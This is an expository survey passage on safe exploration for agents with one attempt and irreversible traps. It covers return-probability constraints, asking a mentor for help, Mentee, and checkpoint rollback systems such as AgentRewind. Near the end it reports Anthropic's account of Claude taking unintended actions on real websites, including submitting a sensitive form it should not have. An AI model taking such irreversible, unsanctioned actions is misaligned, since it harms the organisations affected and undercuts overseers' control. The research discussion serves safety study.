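Theory is of little help in a single attempt, even when there are no traps. Bartlett and Tewari's regret bound, ignoring constants and logarithms, is $D_{\text{ow}} S \sqrt{AT}$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps. In a small world with 1,000 states, four actions and a one-way diameter of 100, the bound is less than $T$, the largest possible regret, only after about 40 billion steps. An agent with 200,000 steps has to rely on prior data to finish quickly, and no theorem cited here guarantees that it will.

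The impossibility results rule out a general guarantee of success when there are traps, but a robot may well finish its task before it meets one. Its chances depend on the total risk of the steps it takes. SAC's random exploration adds some risk at every step near a hazard. ROAM chooses among behaviours learned beforehand, which should involve fewer untried movements, but nobody has measured whether this leads to fewer fatal mistakes.

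Returning to familiar states is safer only if those states are safe. Prior data from ordinary training don't show whether they are, because the agent was reset after each failure. If an agent fell off a ledge a hundred times in training, its data include many states close to the ledge, and all of them count as familiar. QWALE would give these states less weight if their Q-values were low. But when the reward is given only at the goal, a state near a ledge can have a high Q-value because it is also near the goal.

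A value function for dead ends, like that of Fatemi and colleagues, could distinguish the two kinds of familiar state. Engineers could train it on failures in a simulator, where a fall does no damage, and the agent could use it from the first step. It would cover hazards that also existed in the simulator, such as ledges and stairwells, but would not reliably detect a trap that the change created, such as a floor that looks intact but lost its supports in the collapse.

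## Keeping a way back, asking for help and undoing actions

An agent can't recognise every trap in advance, but it can make a wrong guess less likely to end the attempt. It can limit its exploration to places where it can probably turn back, ask a mentor (a person or a trusted policy) when it is unsure, or work on a system that can restore an earlier state. Each safeguard needs something that the pure single-life setting doesn't provide.

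### Exploring only where return is likely

A careful skier doesn't go down into a valley that has no lift back up. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this kind of caution into a constraint on exploration. Their agent has a home state $s_0$ and a belief $\beta$, which assigns probabilities to the possible dynamics of its environment. Suppose somebody recalls the agent at a random time $T$. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ that would then bring the agent home with probability at least $\delta$:

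$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\!\left[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\right] \ge \delta.$$

Here $P$ is the dynamics drawn from the belief, $S_T$ is the agent's state at the recall, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 otherwise. Among the policies that satisfy this constraint, the agent looks for the one that maximizes expected reward plus an exploration bonus.

The same return policy has to work under all the possible dynamics. Suppose a cellar has two staircases, one sound and one about to collapse, and the agent can't tell which is which. A way out exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of picking it. The constraint also applies to whole policies, because an action that is acceptable once, such as crossing a weak bridge, can be reckless when repeated.

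Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy satisfies the constraint, so no known algorithm does this efficiently in every case. They therefore use a stricter constraint that is easier to compute. They average the possible dynamics into a single environment, $p = \mathbb{E}_\beta[P]$, and add a penalty for each uncertain transition:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\bigl[\min\bigl(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\bigr)\bigr].$$

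The penalty is zero if the agent knows what the action does, and negative otherwise. The chance of returning computed with this penalty is never higher than the true chance under the belief, so any policy that passes the stricter test is $\delta$-safe.

Suppose a rover's only way home is up a ledge it hasn't seen yet, with an estimated 80% chance that the ledge is low enough to climb. In the averaged environment, each try succeeds with probability 0.8 and the rover can try again after a failure, so without a penalty its computed chance of return would be 1. But a ledge that is too high on the first try is still too high on the second. The penalty corrects for counting these retries. It is $-2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.32$ per try, so the computed chance of return $v$ satisfies $v = 0.8 + 0.2v - 0.32$, which gives 0.6. The method therefore puts the risk of not returning at 40%, twice the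 actual 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise found the penalty about twice as large as necessary in such terrain.

The agent then plans in two stages:

1. It finds the return policy with the highest computed chance of getting home from each state.
2. It finds the best exploration policy for which this chance, averaged over the possible recall times and reduced by the penalties, is at least $\delta$.

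Linear programming solves both problems. The agent takes one step, updates its belief with what it observes, and plans again.

### A rover on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method with a simulated rover on a real elevation map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It could measure heights from a distance, but less accurately as the distance grew. The table shows how much each rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (the entropy of its height map) in 15,000 steps.

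| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest of these constraints more than doubled what the rover learned. But the rover learned only about a fifth as much at 98% as at 70%. Requiring a 100% chance ruled out safe exploration altogether. With the constraint at 98% but no penalty, the rover did as badly as with no constraint. The researchers report one result per setting on one map, so the exact ratios may not hold on other terrain.

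The guarantee's percentages also apply to each plan separately, because in the published pseudocode the rover's current position becomes its new home at every step. The guarantee is therefore weaker over a long attempt. If a rover took 35 independent 2% risks of losing its way back, it would have only a 49% chance of never losing it.

### When the goal lies past a point of no return

Suppose the rover's task is to reach the floor of a crater whose walls slope at 20 degrees, which it can drive down but not up. Once it is inside, its chance of return is zero, so having to keep a 98% chance of return almost rules out going in. With the settings of the Mars experiment, the formula allows about a 2 in 100,000 chance of descending at each step, because the recall would probably come before the descent. But when a plan leaves several actions open, the published algorithm takes the safest, so the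 rover would stay on the rim.

In a single-life task, the rover doesn't need to return, so the constraint guarantees that it fails a task it could otherwise complete. It would make more sense to require that success remain reachable. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their framework can also enforce a minimum expected total reward, which is a minimum probability of success if the only reward is 1 for success.

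Even this version can be too strict. If the rover estimates a 90% chance of crossing the crater floor to its target, a required success rate of 98% keeps it on the rim, where it cannot succeed. A single-life agent should therefore maximise its chance of success, and use a fixed threshold only if it has an acceptable alternative to continuing. If people want the rover back, or if it could harm someone, the agent should take that into account too.

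To keep a way back, an agent needs a roughly accurate belief about the target environment. The Mars rover had an elevation map of the area it was exploring and could examine a slope before driving onto it. A single-life agent has no such map, and it can't learn from its prior data how likely each change is. If a rescue robot believes a floor has a 1% chance of collapsing when the true chance is 30%, every plan that crosses the floor may be $\delta$-safe under that belief and still be dangerous.

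### Why asking now and then is not enough

An agent that doesn't know whether a floor will hold could ask someone who does. Single-life rules forbid this, but an engineer might relax them if a few questions would make the attempt safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how many questions an agent needs.

At each step $t$, their agent observes a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what it would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of its payoffs, and its regret is the difference between the mentor's product and its own:

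$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice it can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was. As the attempt gets longer, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help should approach zero. The usual standard requires only that the *average* regret approach zero, which would still allow the risks to add up to near-certain catastrophe.

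The agent can't ask about everything, so it has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's action in a similar situation is almost as safe as its action in the present one:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

A smaller $L$ means that advice remains valid over a greater distance.

Even with this assumption, they prove that in the worst case, the regret of an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. To prove this, they draw each situation at random from the interval between 0 and 1 and divide the interval into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The safe action is chosen independently for each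 section, so an answer about one section provides no information about the others.

Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it picks the wrong action in about half of those. Each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, and never more than 1 in 20,000. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000. It makes so many mistakes because it has far more separate facts to learn than questions it can ask.

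### When the questions can fade out

The construction requires a mentor whose policy becomes more complex as the attempt gets longer. Plaut and colleagues show that regret and the rate at which the agent asks questions can both fall to zero if the agent knows a simple enough set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's.

They measure simplicity by the *VC dimension* $d$. With two possible actions, this is the largest number of situations for which the set of policies includes one for every combination of actions. For example, policies of the form "turn back if the slope is steeper than some limit" have a VC dimension of 1 because, given two slopes, no limit makes a rover turn back on the gentler one and continue on the steeper one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are *smooth*, meaning that no small group of them comes up far more often than in a uniform random draw.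 If an adversary can choose every situation, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

The algorithm asks the mentor for help in two cases. First, it asks at random steps and gives less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the mentor's answers, which limits how often the agent acts differently from the mentor. Second, it asks when the agent is about to take an action that the mentor has not taken in any similar stored situation, which limits the harm each difference can do. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the regret shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/(2n+1)} \log T$, up to constants.

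The agent in this model aims only to avoid catastrophe and gets no credit for finishing a task. Plaut and colleagues end the paper by asking whether an agent with one attempt and some irreversible actions can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. This open problem closely resembles a single-life attempt with traps.

### Acting in familiar states and asking elsewhere

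The 2025 paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, proves that an agent can learn safely by asking a mentor for help, even when some actions can't be undone. In its model, the agent's actions determine which states it reaches. Regret is the difference in reward between two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the agent goes through the wrong one of two doors and can't go back, its regret is therefore still growing thousands of steps later.

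The agent has a default algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions. At each step, it does the following:

1. It gets a proposed action from the default algorithm.
2. It finds the most similar stored state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If the distance to that state is at most $\varepsilon$, it takes the proposed action. It also asks occasionally at random, to improve the default algorithm.
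4. If the distance is greater, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer.

Suppose a rover's state is just the slope ahead of it, and $\varepsilon$ is 3 degrees. The mentor has driven on at 10 degrees and turned back at 30. If the default algorithm proposes driving on at 12 degrees, the rover does so, because the mentor drove on at a slope only 2 degrees away. If it proposes driving on at 20 degrees, the rover asks for help, because the nearest slope where the mentor drove on is 10 degrees away. The rover would also ask if the algorithm proposed turning back at 12 degrees, because the mentor has only turned back at a slope 18 degrees away, so familiarity depends on the proposed action as well as the state.

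The proof connects reward to catastrophe avoidance by bounding how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do. If the chance of a harmful departure over the whole attempt is at most $R$, and a departure reduces reward by at most one unit per step, the regret is at most about $(T+1)R$. The rule makes $R$ shrink as $T$ grows, so the regret grows more slowly than $T$.

With smooth states and a set of policies of VC dimension $d$, the bounds are

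$$\text{regret} = O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \text{questions} = O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + D\right)\right).$$

In these bounds, $\sigma$ measures smoothness and is higher for smoother states, and $D$ is the expected $n$-th power of the distance between the two most different states visited. The exponent is close to 1 unless $n$ is small. The next table includes only the power of $T$, so it shows how the bound scales with $T$ and is not a forecast.

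| Numbers that describe a state | Questions in 200,000 steps | Steps before the share of questions falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 (5%) | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 26,000 (13%) | $10^{12}$ |
| 12 | 125,000 (63%) | $10^{52}$ |

The states in Chen and colleagues' mug and point-mass tasks have at most 12 numbers, while a camera image has many thousands. Even the 9,500 answers in the first row would be impractical for a distant rover. Moldovan and Abbeel give the communication delay to Mars as 16.6 minutes, so waiting that long for each answer would take about 110 days.

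Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that an initial dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to ask about the whole state space. A single-life agent has prior data, but that data records a half-trained agent's actions in the old environment, which can't replace a mentor's actions in the new one.

The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. In camera images, a floor that has lost its supports may look almost identical to a sound one. Local generalisation then fails, because the mentor's advice for the sound floor is deadly on the unsupported one. The theory requires a distance measure that puts the two floors far apart, which a robot with only a camera may be unable to compute.

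### Letting the mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that agents that keep trying everything end up destroyed or incapacitated, designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor and otherwise takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward. Mentee asks for help when it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor, whereas the agent of Plaut and colleagues mainly asks when it would otherwise have to rely on examples unlike its current situation.

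Mentee has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. It lets the mentor choose the next action with probability

$$\beta = \sum_{m \ge 1} \frac{1}{m(m+1)} \cdot \frac{q_{m,0} + q_{m,1} + \dots + q_{m,m-1}}{m}, \qquad q_{m,k} = \min\bigl(1,\; \eta\, I_{m,k}/m\bigr),$$

where $I_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from watching the mentor for $m$ steps, and $\eta$ is a constant. The weights $1/(m(m+1))$ add up to 1, so Mentee defers all the time only if it expects plenty of information over every time span. Its initial uncertainty is finite, and so is the total information it can gain. Cohen and colleagues prove that $\beta$ therefore falls to zero, while Mentee's prospects eventually become at least as good as the mentor's would be from the same position.

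This guarantee is weaker than that of Plaut and colleagues because it compares Mentee with its mentor "from the same position". If Mentee falls into a pit, the benchmark drops too, as it does with asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, because Mentee may still enter a trap when it acts on a mistaken prediction. However, Mentee can outperform its mentor, while the bounds of Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent approaches the mentor's performance.

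Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. A mentor that moves at random is easy to outperform, but the test shows that a mentor who knows only what to avoid can still be useful.

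### Restoring an earlier state

A software agent can undo its changes in a way that a rover cannot, because a computer can copy files before the agent changes them. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to let a language model go back when its work on an engineering task goes wrong. Whenever the model makes a decision, the system saves a *checkpoint* of the model's context (the text it works from) and the files in its workspace. If the model decides that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned. The system then restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note.

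The researchers built MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 tasks that each have several related requirements. Some tasks contain traps. In one, the agent has to delete leaked passwords from a project's history and recover colleagues' lost work from the same history. If it deletes the old records first, the lost work can't be recovered. Every task can be solved without rewinding, but an agent can easily do things in the wrong order.

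With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. On an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Restarting with notes from earlier attempts gave only 70.8% on that benchmark, perhaps because a restart also discards good work.

In one MettleBench task, the agent had to repair a software library and list a set of image files, including six deliberately damaged ones that had to stay unchanged. The agent ran the listing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. Without a checkpoint, it could only make new damaged files, and these didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before it ran the program, kept its repairs to the library, and completed the task with the right setting.

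Zhuang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. Success on MettleBench fell to 65.9% when the system restored the files but not the context, and to 51.2% without the notes. When it restored the context but not the files, success was 43.9%, lower than the 62.2% without any rewinding. This is probably because the restored context describes files that have since changed, so the model acts on wrong information about its workspace.

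### Deciding what survives a rollback

Going back also makes some of the agent's knowledge out of date. If an agent takes a key from a drawer and then returns to an earlier state, it no longer has the key, but it can still use what it learned about where the key is. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, rollback-induced reflection, on this distinction. The method stores the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure in a memory outside the checkpoints. This memory leaves out the agent's current position and possessions, which come from the restored checkpoint.

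In this method, the acting agent can ask to go back, but a separate reviewer using the same language model decides whether it should. The reviewer also checks progress every four to eight steps by default, and sooner if the last review raised concerns. If it approves a rollback, a selector narrows down which part of the run caused the failure, then looks for the latest checkpoint in that part where the obstacle is absent, to keep as much good work as possible.

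Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. It raised the average success rate by 3.04 to 6.57 percentage points, depending on the language model, over the best of five other methods, which did not include AgentRewind. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the full method succeeded in 76.75% of cases, compared with 69.37% with rollback but no memory and 70.48% with memory but no rollback. The method rolled back only about once per task.

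Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent to an earlier point in the attempt, so strict single-life rules forbid it. One could object that an agent restoring its own backups is using an action its environment offers. On that view, a backup removes some traps from the environment, much as Chen and colleagues removed one by letting their simulated cheetah get up after a fall. In either case, the agent still has to notice that something went wrong. On MettleBench, an outside program reports which requirement the agent failed, but a single-life agent would not get such reports.

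### What a checkpoint cannot reach

A system can restore only what it has a copy of and can overwrite. AgentRewind restores the files in one workspace. Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests, calls to external services or other effects outside those files. The household and science tasks of Yu and colleagues don't have this limit, because they take place entirely in simulations that the researchers control.

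On the live internet, much of what an agent changes belongs to somebody else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In one kind of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Anthropic doesn't name the organisations involved and gives few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal.

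If Claude had been running with checkpoints, the system could have restored its files and context to the moment before it submitted the form, but the organisation would still have had it. To undo the submission, the system would have needed someone there to find the form and discard it. Some of the cases in the report involved US government agencies' websites, and Anthropic notified each agency.

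A rollback could even make such a mistake worse. It restores the agent's context from before the submission, so unless the agent's notes mention the form, the agent has no record of sending it and may send it again. Yu and colleagues keep claims that a rollback has made false out of their agent's memory. But the agent must remember actions outside the checkpoint, because a rollback doesn't undo their effects.

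Engineers can reduce the problem by separating actions that can be undone from those that can't. An agent could work freely on files that the system can restore, but need a mentor's approval to submit a form, send a message or make a payment. It would then ask far fewer questions than if it asked about every unfamiliar state. If no mentor is available, the agent can at least prepare and check all the reversible work before it takes a step it can't undo.

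This division helps a software agent more than a robot under rubble. The robot can save its map and policy weights, but nearly all its important actions move its body or the objects around it, and restoring a checkpoint can't undo those.
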